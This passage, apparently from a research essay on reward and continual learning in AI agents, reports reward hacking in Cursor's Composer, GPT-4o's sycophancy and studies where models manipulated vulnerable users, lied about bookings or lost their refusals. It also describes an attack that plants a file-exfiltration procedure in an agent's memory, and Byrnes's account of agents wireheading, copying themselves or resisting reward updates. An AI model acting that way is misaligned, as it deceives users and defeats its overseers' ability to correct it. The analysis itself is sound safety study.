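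The other case was harder to spot. Cursor based part of the reward on the edits Composer made, so Composer could not be penalized for code it did not write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Some questions are useful, but the reward never gave Composer a reason to stop asking, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward function.

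Tab's reward also gives 0 for doing nothing, which is sensible because the user hasn't asked for anything and Cursor wants the model to hold back. A Composer user has asked for an edit, so the same feature can be a loophole there.

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on real use gives a model more to exploit, including every step in how the company collects data. But they argue that it also makes cheating harder to hide. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, whereas real users will notice that their work isn't getting done, so each attempted hack alerts the company to a flaw in its training.

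This is plausible for the two hacks they describe, since someone who asks for working code will not be happy with a broken call. But it depends on users disliking the hack, and people often like flattery.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o on 24 April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Users soon found it sycophantic, a term that Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* applies to models that exploit quirks in the people judging them instead of improving their answers. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

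OpenAI froze the weights before release, so this was an ordinary training update, not continual learning. It is relevant here because users' approval was part of the reward.

During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

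To see how a small change could do this, suppose the total reward is a weighted average of the primary signal and the thumbs signal, and the model can give either an honest or a flattering answer.

| Answer | Primary signal | Thumbs signal | Total with 30% weight on thumbs | Total with 40% weight on thumbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

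Training favours the answer with the higher total score. The honest answer scores higher when thumbs ratings have 30% of the weight, but raising that to 40% puts the flattering answer ahead.

OpenAI published no such weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data. Each change had looked good when OpenAI tested it separately. The ratings probably contributed to the flattery, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

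OpenAI's test results before release mostly looked good. Its safety tests concentrated on harm by malicious users, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the small group of users who tried the new version in a live trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI trusted them over the testers. It later called this the wrong decision.

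The trial was a weak check because it relied partly on the same thumbs ratings that had helped to train the model. If a model learns to get more approval, a test that measures approval will show an improvement whether or not the answers are better. Cursor's live test has a milder form of this problem, since it measures whether edits persist and users are satisfied, and Cursor trains Composer to produce similar outcomes.

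By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it started restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help when users tire of flattery after a few weeks, but it would do less for someone who grows dependent on it and remains satisfied for months.

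### Simulated users who could be manipulated

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied the effects of this kind of reward five months before the update. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. After each round of conversations, training made well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

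The experiment had four settings. In the first, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. In the second, users wanted advice about whether to try something harmful for the first time. In the third, they asked political questions. In the fourth, they wanted to book tickets through an assistant whose booking tool failed without their seeing it. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. For instance, the therapy chatbot encouraged the drug use, and the booking assistant claimed to have booked the tickets.

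Williams and colleagues then made most of the therapy users give sensible feedback and only a few "gameable", meaning that the chatbot could get a good rating from them by harmful means. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did this even when the background information did not describe the gameable users as gullible.

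To see why, suppose 2% of users are vulnerable and rate encouragement 1 and sound advice −1, while other users do the opposite. Encouraging everyone earns an average rating of 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, giving everyone sound advice earns 0.96, and treating the two groups differently earns 1. The extra 0.04 comes entirely from conversations with vulnerable users. Encouragement always earns more in those conversations, so training steadily favours it there, even though the average barely changes.

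Standard tests missed the harm because it was so narrow. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the model scored about the same on tests for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training examples, improved the test scores but did little to stop the harm. Having a second language model remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the booking assistant from lying about its success. But the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

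The experiment's obvious weakness is that the researchers instructed some of the simulated users to reward bad behaviour. The experiment shows that a model can learn to find and exploit such people if they exist, but not how common they are. The harm also appeared in other models with up to 27 billion weights, so the result is less likely to be a quirk of one small model. Williams and colleagues expected the harm to be worse if a separate model were trained for each user, which is a problem for the personal copies that Javed wants.

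### Evidence from real users

Later work suggests that real people do sometimes reward answers that may harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to hand over personal judgements and decisions. Severe cases were rare. Even the most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

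In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, however, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation. Some users also regretted sending personal messages that Claude had written for them, because the messages did not sound like them. A thumbs-up given when the message first appears cannot reflect that later regret. People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and this was not a training experiment, but the ratings suggest that a model trained on them would learn to have these risky conversations more often.

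Meta has run that kind of training with real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which answers from Meta's chatbot would receive a heart emoji. They then trained three versions of a language model with rewards for helpfulness and safety, each with a different weight on predicted hearts. In a live test, each version answered about a million prompts.

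| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The model learned to say goodbye because users often gave a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. Han and colleagues found that such goodbyes limited how much weight they could put on hearts.

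The 28% gain is also small in absolute terms. Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart to begin with, so the increase amounts to about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. In their introduction, Han and colleagues describe the gain as coming "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the helpfulness score fell by 16%, which is a large loss for so few extra hearts.

A second Meta team had similar trouble with the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) concluded in *CharacterFlywheel* that predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up or keep chatting were unsuitable as direct rewards. Users tended to rate a character's final answer but not its clarifying questions, so the signal favoured long answers over questions. Composer's reward instead produced too many questions. Users also gave many ratings at the end of a conversation, where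 thanks and flattery are common.

The team optimized its twelfth version too hard for such a score. A reward model trained on user traffic rated that version's answers higher in 70.7% of comparisons, but people engaged less with the characters. Nie and colleagues afterwards treated any score above 65% as a warning sign. They still use predicted thumbs-up ratings, but only to help choose training examples.

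All these products pool feedback from many people, which should limit any one user's influence but doesn't eliminate it. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a few malicious ratings from ordinary users can put false information into the answers a model gives everyone.

### Approval and outcome

Silver and Sutton count a person's opinion as a grounded reward if it comes after the consequences of an action. By this standard, whether a thumbs-up is grounded depends on what the answer was for. A thumbs-up for a joke is grounded, because the joke was only meant to make the user laugh. A thumbs-up for medical advice usually isn't, because the user gives it before trying the advice.

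Whether a user rewards or punishes an action can depend on when they rate it. In Williams and colleagues' booking experiment, a user who gives a rating right away rewards the lie about the tickets, but would punish it if they waited until they were at the airport to give the rating.

Tab's reward is mostly approval, since the programmer accepts a suggestion before the new code has run. This approval is fairly trustworthy, because people are good at recognising the line they were about to type. Composer is measured, among other things, on whether its edits stay in the user's code, which is closer to an outcome. Users often run code before deciding to keep it, so whether it works can affect the reward.

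But a user may keep faulty code because they haven't read it or because the fault hasn't shown yet. A function that mishandles leap years could stay in place until 29 February, long after Composer has received its feedback. The measure also leaves out effects on people other than the programmer, such as a customer whose data the new code exposes.

A company can ground the reward more firmly by basing it on automatic tests. For Composer 2.5, Cursor has an agent delete a feature from an existing program, and the model has to rebuild it. The reward depends on whether the program then passes its tests. Cursor still saw unexpected reward hacking as the model became more capable. Tests remove the incentive to please a person, but the model can still earn reward by passing them without building the feature properly.

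Some developers see real reactions as a protection against reward hacking. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), about a video recommendation system, argues that user feedback directly reflects what people prefer, whereas a system can exploit the errors of a trained reward model. In a live test, training on real feedback raised watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for training with the reward model. This is decent evidence that a real reaction is a better reward than a prediction of it. But the improvement was in watch time, and people may watch for longer without being glad they did. Real reactions also may not prevent reward hacking, since the GPT-4o ratings were real reactions too.

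### The two products and the five features

| Feature of the animal arrangement | Cursor's Tab and Composer | GPT-4o's April 2025 update |
|---|---|---|
| An outside process sets the reinforcers in advance | Partly: Cursor sets them, then revises them when a model exploits them | Yes, for a single period of training |
| They drive learning throughout life | Partly: training continues, but each version is fixed while people use it | No: the rewards stopped before release |
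| Consequences trigger them | Partly: more so for code that users keep than for suggestions they accept | Mostly no: people usually rated the answer itself |
| They are many, and depend on the state of the body | Several signals, but no bodily state | Several signals, but no bodily state |
| Learning cannot rewrite them | Yes for the code, but Composer could keep its failures out of the data | Yes for the code, but flattery could win better ratings |

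Cursor comes closest to the second feature, but without solving the problems that Sutton's programme addresses. It doesn't need an individual agent that remembers everything it has experienced, because it can mix data from millions of users, test each new version and discard a bad one. A series of models persists, and the company revises their rewards along the way. In this respect the series resembles a lineage under selection more than the life of one animal.

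On the fifth feature, neither model altered the code that computed its rewards. But Composer influenced which of its actions the code would count, and GPT-4o's training favoured answers that people rated too generously. Both rewards depended on reports, from software for Composer and from people for GPT-4o, and training made the reports more favourable without improving the work. An animal's pain does not depend on a report, so the animal cannot stop a burn from hurting by failing to report it.

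## Language-model agents that learn from their own deployment records

Cursor improves its models with a reward that it computes from users' reactions. In 2026, several research groups worked with records of what agents did in use and what happened next. They called the result continual or online learning, but some of these agents change without any lasting reward signal.

### Lessons that a model writes for itself

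In use, an agent usually gets text, such as an error message, instead of a score. Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, present a method that learns from such text alone:

1. The developer collects records of the model at work.
2. The model reads the records one after another and writes down lessons that might help it later.
3. The developer makes a fixed copy of the model, called the teacher, and puts the lessons in its input. The original model, the student, responds to situations from the records without seeing the lessons.
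4. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities for each next token closer to the teacher's.
5. The improved model goes back into use, and the cycle starts again.

The quantity that training reduces is a measure of how far apart the two sets of probabilities are:

loss = sum over options of student's probability × ln(student's probability ÷ teacher's probability)

Suppose the student is crossing a frozen lake and gives a probability of 0.5 to stepping right, into a hole, and 0.5 to stepping down. The teacher has read a lesson about holes and gives these moves 0.1 and 0.9. The loss is 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.9) ≈ 0.51, and it falls to zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. The formula doesn't include whether anyone fell into the hole, so if the lesson were wrong, training would teach the wrong move just as efficiently.

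Dong and colleagues tested the method on two small text games and removed the rules, so the model had to work out what the symbols meant. In Frozen Lake, a model with 1.7 billion weights reached the goal on 7.3% of test maps without lessons, 23.8% with its lessons in the input and 31.1% after training. In Sokoban, where the player pushes a box onto a target, a larger model's success rate rose from 7.5% to 18.2% with lessons in the input and 21.4% after training. Most of the Sokoban gain depended on writing lessons, since using the raw records instead gave only 10.9% with them in the input and 7.8% after training. The model also largely kept its score on a separate test of following instructions, so the method caused little catastrophic forgetting there.

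These tests are modest. The Frozen Lake grid has nine squares, two of them holes. With the start and goal in fixed corners, only 21 layouts are possible, so most of the test maps probably appeared in training. The Sokoban result is better evidence because its grid is larger.

Dong and colleagues call the method "reward-free" because nobody supplies a score or trains a reward model. But they also describe the teacher as an effective reward model, because it provides a signal for every token. The model distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones by interpreting the game's text, which shows when the player reaches the goal or falls into a hole. Its instructions are to reach the goal. Without them, it would have no reason to treat falling into a hole as bad, whereas a rat finds a shock unpleasant without any instructions.

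### A reward from a programmed grader

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), short for "continual learning as a service", does use a reward. An application uses the model through an ordinary chat interface. In the background, the system stores recent interactions and their rewards in a replay buffer, which holds up to 512 examples. It repeatedly draws random batches of 32 to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the model. It then loads the updated adapter into the running model.

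The model had to follow several rules in its standing instructions while a second model tried to make it break one. The attacker had up to three attempts per scenario and was told whether each had worked. Each scenario had its own program, which checked every reply and gave a reward of 1 if the model had followed the rules and 0 if it had not. The 100 scenarios were in five groups of 20.

| Method | Attacks resisted at the end | Points lost on earlier groups |
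|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 27.2% | – |
| Past feedback kept in the input | 24.1% | 8.9 |
| Weight updates with REINFORCE++ | 43.9% | 8.3 |
| Weight updates with PPO | 49.0% | 5.4 |
| Weight updates with self-distillation | 75.2% | 4.2 |

REINFORCE++ and PPO learn from the score. Self-distillation uses a teacher, much as Dong and colleagues do, but this teacher is given the grader's verdict as text. After a failure, the text includes an explanation that the user's message was an attack and that the standing instructions take priority. This hint may account for some of self-distillation's higher scores. All the reported scores come from attacks, so they can't show whether the model became too likely to treat ordinary users' messages as attacks.

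Replay helped because each interaction happens only once. With REINFORCE++, the final success rate was 31.2% when the system dropped each example after one update and 43.9% when it kept examples for up to 25 updates. When it kept them for up to 50, training collapsed because the model had changed too much since it produced the old examples.

The version of learning through the input that looks useless in the table kept raw feedback and deleted the oldest entries when it ran out of room. Dong and colleagues' experiment suggests that written lessons would have done better.

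Of the systems discussed here, CLaaS comes closest to lifelong reward, but the reward lasts only as long as someone supplies a grader for each new situation. Fallah and colleagues hope to replace the graders with signals from the environment, including judgements by other language models.

### Frozen weights and a growing store of rules

An agent can also improve while its weights stay frozen. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) connected language models to a memory made by their employer, The Memory Company, and tested the models on 97 banking tasks. In each task, the agent serves a simulated customer and has to find the bank's rules in about 700 documents. A program then checks whether the bank's database is in the right state.

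The agent started with an empty memory and attempted every task four times. After each conversation, it wrote one rule of the form "when this happens, do that", which it could search for later. In one version, the agent was told only whether it had succeeded. After a failure, it could record what to avoid but not a guess at the solution, because it couldn't know the right one. In another version, it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure.

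Across all four attempts, Mistral Large succeeded 6.4% of the time without memory, 10.3% with verdicts alone and 17.0% with corrections. Of the 84 tasks it never solved without memory, it solved 5 at least once with verdicts and 22 with corrections. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, went from 24.8% to 39.7% with corrections. Mistral Large therefore benefited most from corrections, which contained the answer. In a real bank, that answer would have to come from an employee or a resolved complaint.

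The agent improved mostly on tasks it had already attempted. When it first attempted the last tasks, its memory already held lessons from most of the others, but success on first attempts was about the same as without memory. Tablan and colleagues attribute this to the tasks having little in common. They argue that the memory was more than a list of answers, because the customers behaved differently each time and a different model could use the rules. Mistral Large did better with the rules Claude had written (28.9%) than with its own. The feedback was always correct, which it would not be in a real bank.

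### Does learning from notes count as reinforcement?

Weight changes don't seem to be necessary for reinforcement. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews agents that solve new tasks by using a history of their actions and observations, without changing their weights. Silver and Sutton allow for this kind of adaptation in their footnote, but Sutton and Javed insist that the weights must change.

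Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning without training* that text in the input can have the same kind of effect on a layer of the network as a change in its weights. The stored weights stay the same, so the effect disappears when the text is removed.

Whether the system is built to seek the signal matters more. In CLaaS, the training algorithm makes replies that received a 1 more likely, whatever the model has been told about its purpose. In Tablan and colleagues' system, the verdict has an effect because the model is prompted to update its memory so that future conversations go better. If the model were prompted to write rules that made them go worse, the same verdicts could make the agent worse. The verdict is a reinforcer only in a loose sense, because the agent uses it as feedback for following an instruction. A model trained beforehand to raise any score in its input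 would be a stronger case of reinforcement.

Reward can also be used only at first, to train the ability to learn. Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026), in *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, used reinforcement learning to train a "reflector", a model that reads an agent's records and rewrites its standing instructions. The reward was the agent's average score when it retried the same tasks with the new instructions. Without further weight changes, the trained reflectors did better than an untrained one on most new kinds of task. This is a bit like evolution producing an animal that learns well but has no innate rewards.

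A written rule also stays in the file until something changes or deletes it, whereas a learned value fades automatically when the reward stops. Tablan and colleagues' memory system partly compensates by having the agent rate the rules it retrieves and ranking poorly rated ones lower in later searches.

### What lasts, and what people can delete

One model can use notes that another wrote. Rules written by Claude helped Mistral Large, so a company could replace its model and keep what the old one had learned. Weight changes normally apply to only one model, so a new model would need to learn the lessons again.

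Notes are also easier to inspect than weights. Shalev and colleagues count it as an advantage that people can read what their agents have learned. If an agent writes that customers like unnecessary refunds, a manager can delete that rule. A developer can't usually find such a rule in the weights, but can return to an earlier version of the model. With CLaaS, the developer could remove the whole adapter, but the model would lose everything it had learned since release. In Dong and colleagues' method, the lessons exist as text before training, so somebody could check them first.

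Deleting a bad rule may still not remove it completely, because the memory system that Tablan and colleagues used also combines related rules into more general ones, which could contain the same error.

Notes and weight updates do not by themselves give an agent an innate goal. An agent that keeps notes gets its aims from its instructions and from habits formed in training, such as refusing dangerous requests. If new experience weakens those habits, the agent has no innate punishment to restore them.

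### Measured declines in safety

An agent's habit of refusing harmful requests can weaken when it learns from its own records. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested agents that changed their own memory, weights, tools or workflow (the sequence of steps they follow). One agent spent three rounds fixing software problems and wrote down the strategies it had used. With these notes in its input, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%.

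Another agent optimised its workflow for ordinary programming tasks, and its refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow looked harmless, since it only produced three solutions and combined them into one. But the combining step favoured detailed answers, and for one harmful request it selected code that contacted an attacker's server over code that only printed a message.

Agents that retrained their own weights also became less safe. *SEAgent*, which learns to use a computer by practising on increasingly difficult tasks, lost its ability to refuse harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites. Its rate of completed unsafe actions rose from 39.5% to 55.3%, according to *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026).

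In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined whether harmless experience alone could cause the decline. They gave notes from only harmless tasks to agents built on seven models, then tested the agents on harmful tasks. With all seven models, the agents became less safe on all three tests.

| Study | Source of the change | Model | Harmful tasks carried out before | After |
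|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Notes from fixing software | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Shao and colleagues | Workflow optimised for coding | Qwen2.5-72B | 54.4% | 83.1% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Notes from harmless web tasks | GPT-4o | 37.0% | 50.0% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Notes from harmless web tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0% | 23.0% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Notes from harmless household tasks | GPT-4o | 21.2% | 29.0% |

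Longer inputs can also make models behave worse, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o carried out 38% of the harmful web tasks with the longer instructions and 51% with the notes, so the content of the notes was the main cause. The researchers read the cases that had turned unsafe and found that most of the notes responsible described how to carry out tasks. A note about lighting a stove is harmless in itself, but it makes an agent more likely to light one when it should refuse.

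Adding past refusals to the memory reduced the harm, but the agent then did worse on ordinary tasks, apparently because it refused too often. When Shao and colleagues told their software agent to treat its notes only as references, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Emptying the memory would at least restore the original agent, since its weights hadn't changed. Retrained weights are harder to repair. For one self-trained model, additional safety training raised the share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training.

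### When notes turn feedback into a goal

An agent can also game feedback through its notes. In one of Shao and colleagues' simulations, a customer service agent behaved safely for about 50 conversations, then granted an unreasonable refund and got a high rating. By the 60th conversation, it had begun to associate refunds with high ratings and was behaving far less safely. Its notes recorded which actions had earned high ratings, although no one had trained it to maximise them.

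The researchers also wrote 40 histories by hand to test whether models would follow misleading patterns of success. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the models that chose actions against the interests of users or the business in more than 60% of cases. None of the tested models did so without the histories. Because these histories were written to mislead, the results don't measure how often real ones would be misleading. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports a similar drift when agents get high rewards for breaking their constraints, and finds that such behaviour can spread from one agent to another.

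An attacker can plant misleading experience in an agent's records. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a coding agent to send private settings files to an outside address and to save the procedure as the team's standard. Later, someone asks only for the standard setup, and the agent sends the files again. The researchers tested 21 combinations of agents and ways of saving skills, all with the same underlying model. Every combination saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in a new session. But nine of the 21 tasks in each test were attacks, a far higher share than most agents would face.

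Their remedy checks each skill when the agent saves it, deletes or narrows the unsafe steps, and makes risky skills less likely to come up in later searches. On one of the agents, this cut harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%. People can edit written procedures this way, but not weights.

Some of the most striking figures in this field exaggerate how much less safe agents become when they modify themselves. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) reports that modified agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while unmodified agents failed none. But the 720 tests came from a search for tests that the unmodified agent would pass and the modified one would fail. Across all 3,435 tests tried, modified agents failed 32% (1,105) and unmodified agents failed 24% (833). That is still a meaningful increase, and it came from changes to the agents' instructions, memory and tools, with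 no change to their weights.

Shao and colleagues found that agents created or reused tools unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. This figure shows a risk, but without a comparison to agents that had not made their own tools, it does not show that the agents became less safe.

### The five features in these systems

People set the signal in advance in both CLaaS and Tablan and colleagues' system, although in the latter the verdict takes effect through a written instruction. Dong and colleagues' method has no built-in reinforcer. Its closest equivalent is the goal in the instructions, which a user could replace by writing one sentence.

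CLaaS continues to learn from reward throughout its use, as long as there are graders for the situations it encounters. The banking agent can keep learning for as long as it receives verdicts, but it learns only by writing notes. Dong and colleagues' method also continues learning after release, but not from reward.

The banking verdict is the clearest example of a signal that comes from an action's consequences, because it depends on what the agent did to the database. The text in Dong and colleagues' games also describes the results of moves. CLaaS's grader checks only the reply, not its consequences.

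None of the systems has many separate reinforcers whose strength depends on a bodily state. CLaaS and the banking agent each receive a single verdict of success or failure, though the banking agent sometimes also gets a correction.

The agent can't change the graders in CLaaS and the banking tasks through ordinary learning. But in Dong and colleagues' method, the model being trained also decides what counts as a useful lesson. After each round, the updated model writes the next set of lessons, so a mistake in its judgement can affect how it judges later experience. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that even a complete record of an agent's updates may not reveal this kind of drift, because the standard for choosing updates may have changed along with the agent.

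## Byrnes's argument that such agents would be dangerous by default

The agents that Shao, Zhao and their colleagues tested started with some habit of refusing harmful requests, and experience weakened it. An agent whose motives came almost entirely from reward would not have that habit in the first place. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) argues that Silver and Sutton's proposal would produce such agents, and that they would resemble human sociopaths. He expects them to cooperate with people only while it benefited them, and then turn on them.

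Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that the most powerful future systems will learn mainly by reinforcement, but he doesn't think anyone knows how to make such systems try to do what their programmers want. He has worked full-time for years on what source code would achieve this, and says that neither he nor anyone else has a good plan.

### Ways to score well on a fitness reward

Byrnes takes his main example from the essay, in which a user asks an assistant to improve their fitness and the reward is a function of heart rate, sleep and steps. To earn the most reward, Byrnes argues, the agent could attach the user's step tracker to a paint shaker, or drug the user to make them sleep longer. If it had enough power, it could force the user to exercise by threatening to kill them, and prevent anyone from switching it off.

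Suppose the reward is 1 point for every 10,000 steps. A user who walks a lot earns the agent about 1 point a day. A shaker that registers 120 steps a minute records 172,800 steps a day, or about 17 points. The programmer could cap the reward at 2 points a day, but the shaker would still reach the cap in under three hours. Requiring the user's heart rate to rise along with the steps would stop the agent from earning reward with the shaker, but not with forced exercise, which raises both.

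An agent with a distant goal also has reasons to gather resources. Byrnes suggests that an agent trying to teach someone Spanish over five years could copy itself and earn or steal money around the world, in case the money proved useful for hiring tutors or bribing the examiner.

This is specification gaming, the best-supported part of the argument. Composer's invalid tool calls and the Meta chatbot's goodbyes are small examples, but those models had few options, so their behaviour was mostly a nuisance. Forced exercise requires an agent that can hold a person captive and search thoroughly enough to find that plan. The example describes what the reward function favours when an agent's abilities are almost unlimited. It gives little reason to fear a health adviser that can only send messages, though the concern grows with each new power the adviser gets.

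### Why people refuse a drug that would reward them

Goal misgeneralisation is the other way an agent's aim can come to differ from its reward. An agent can't receive the reward for a plan before carrying it out, so it has to judge the plan with its value function, which it learned from past rewards. That judgement usually matches the actual reward in familiar situations but may not in new ones.

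Byrnes's clearest example is that many people avoid highly addictive drugs because they don't want to become addicted. Such a drug would produce a strong reward in the brain, but these people decide based on their present values, which are opposed to taking it.

Suppose someone values taking the drug at −5, while the actual reward would be +10. They avoid the drug because they plan with the estimate of −5, and that estimate stays negative only because they never experience the reward. If they took the drug once, the error would be 10 − (−5) = 15. With a learning rate of 0.4, the estimate would rise by 0.4 × 15 = 6, from −5 to +1, and they would then want a second dose.

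Some people go further and change their future rewards to fit their present values. A person with an alcohol problem may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and someone addicted to opioids may take naltrexone, which blocks the drug's effect. This seems admirable because we see it from the person's side. A programmer who had written the person's reward function would see an agent that had come to value something else and was editing the function to protect its new values.

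The same reasoning applies to wireheading, which means acting on the reward signal itself instead of the things it was meant to track. Byrnes doesn't think a reward-driven agent has to do this at the first opportunity. Suppose an agent receives reward whenever someone presses a button on the wall. It will probably come to value the button being pressed, because that has always come just before the reward. Breaking open the wall to short the wire has never led to reward, and it would damage the button. But if the agent did it once, it would learn to want it again, much as a person does with a drug.

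An agent that avoids wireheading is not necessarily safe. If it values button presses, it may still take the button from the person holding it.

### Mistakes that later learning cannot undo

Continual learning corrects much goal misgeneralisation. When an agent tries something new and gets less reward than it expected, it lowers its estimate of that action's value and stops doing it. In the comments under his post, Byrnes imagines an agent that locks up its user, gets no reward, and lets the user go. He accepts that misgeneralisation is usually corrected this way, but he makes two exceptions.

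The first is an act the agent cannot reverse, such as sending a copy of itself to outside computers or rewriting its own reward function. Similarly, a health agent that recommended a fatal dose would learn from the result only after the patient had died.

The second exception is deliberate avoidance. Suppose a health agent once recommended swimming, the user got an ear infection, and the agent's estimate for swimming fell below that of every alternative. If it never recommends swimming again, it never finds out that the infection was bad luck. This hardly matters for swimming, but it matters a great deal if the agent avoids a change to its own reward function. For example, an agent may have learned to value a high step count when its designers plan an update that will reward rest. The agent judges the update by its present values, so it gives a future full of rest a low score. It then has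 the same kind of reason to prevent the update that a person has to refuse the drug.

Lifelong reward therefore gives designers less control than it seems to, because it keeps shaping the agent only if the agent doesn't change or remove it. A rat can do almost nothing to change what its brain finds rewarding. A person can change it a little with medicine, and a program with access to its own files might be able to change it much more.

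This could also help people. An agent that had come to value its user's health might protect that value from a badly designed reward. But the designers would need to get the agent's values right before it could defend them, because later rewards might not correct a mistake.

Continual learning does not correct specification gaming, because the agent's predictions are accurate. If an agent rewarded for a higher step count forces someone to exercise, the count rises, the reward arrives as expected, and the agent becomes more confident in its plan.

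### When an agent plans around being corrected

Developers normally deal with both problems by trial and error. They train an agent and watch what it does. If it misbehaves, they switch it off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. In one well-known case, an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to collect points by spinning in circles instead of following the course. A programmer could fix this by rewarding it for passing waypoints. Cursor repaired Composer's rewards in much the same way.

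In Silver and Sutton's scheme, the user's feedback would make some of these repairs. They claim that the reward function can adapt "to identify and correct any misalignment". On a DeepMind podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver repeated the essay's point about paperclips, but said that he did not claim to have the answers and that an enormous amount of research remained.

Byrnes expects trial and error to keep working for quite a while, and to make its users a lot of money. He thinks it will fail once an agent plans well enough to work around correction. An agent that expects its programmers to switch it off could hide what it is doing or copy itself elsewhere, just as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. It could do this without any hostility towards people, as long as the correction would interrupt one of its goals. There might be warnings first, such as a clumsy attempt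 at deception, but Byrnes fears that developers would train away the visible behaviour and wrongly conclude that they had solved the problem.

The danger depends largely on whether serious faults appear while people can still repair them. One commenter, arguing as Silver might, described alignment as a normal engineering problem that researchers can work on step by step before any agent is able to cause a catastrophe. Byrnes replied that nobody knows whether the problem has a solution. The commenter's view is more plausible if agents get better at deception gradually, since their early attempts would be easy to catch. But catching them helps only if developers then look for the cause, because penalising only the deception they notice may select for agents that hide it better.

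Another commenter thought that companies would have to solve specification gaming anyway, because it also limits what AI can do. An automated researcher that writes convincing papers with false results is not much use. AlphaZero became so strong partly because the rules of chess leave no way to get credit for a win without winning. On this view, extremely capable agents will not arrive until someone has solved much of the alignment problem.

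Byrnes answered with a reward button. The owner tells the agent to earn a large sum of money, waits until the money is in the bank, checks how the agent got it, and only then presses the button. A good enough learner could become very capable this way, even though the reward comes rarely. It would also want the button pressed, and would seize the button if it could. Byrnes compares this to giving someone a few doses of an addictive drug and then demanding work for more.

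This is convincing for tasks whose success eventually becomes obvious. It is less convincing for safety research, as Byrnes says himself, because experts disagree about which solutions would work, and the agent would earn its reward by persuading them. The result could be agents that are excellent at making money but can't be relied on to make AI safer.

Another suggestion was to accept that an agent may have strange motives and to limit what it can do. The commenter who favoured this pointed out that people can reset an AI's memory, so it can't gradually learn to get past its restrictions. People would lose this protection with an agent that has one unbroken stream of experience. Byrnes also thinks it is a bad plan to rely on restrictions to contain hostile agents that keep getting more competent.

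### Where kindness would come from

So far the argument shows that an agent might have a reason to harm people. Most humans sometimes have such reasons too but don't act on them. Byrnes attributes this to innate social drives, which make other people's welfare and approval rewarding in themselves.

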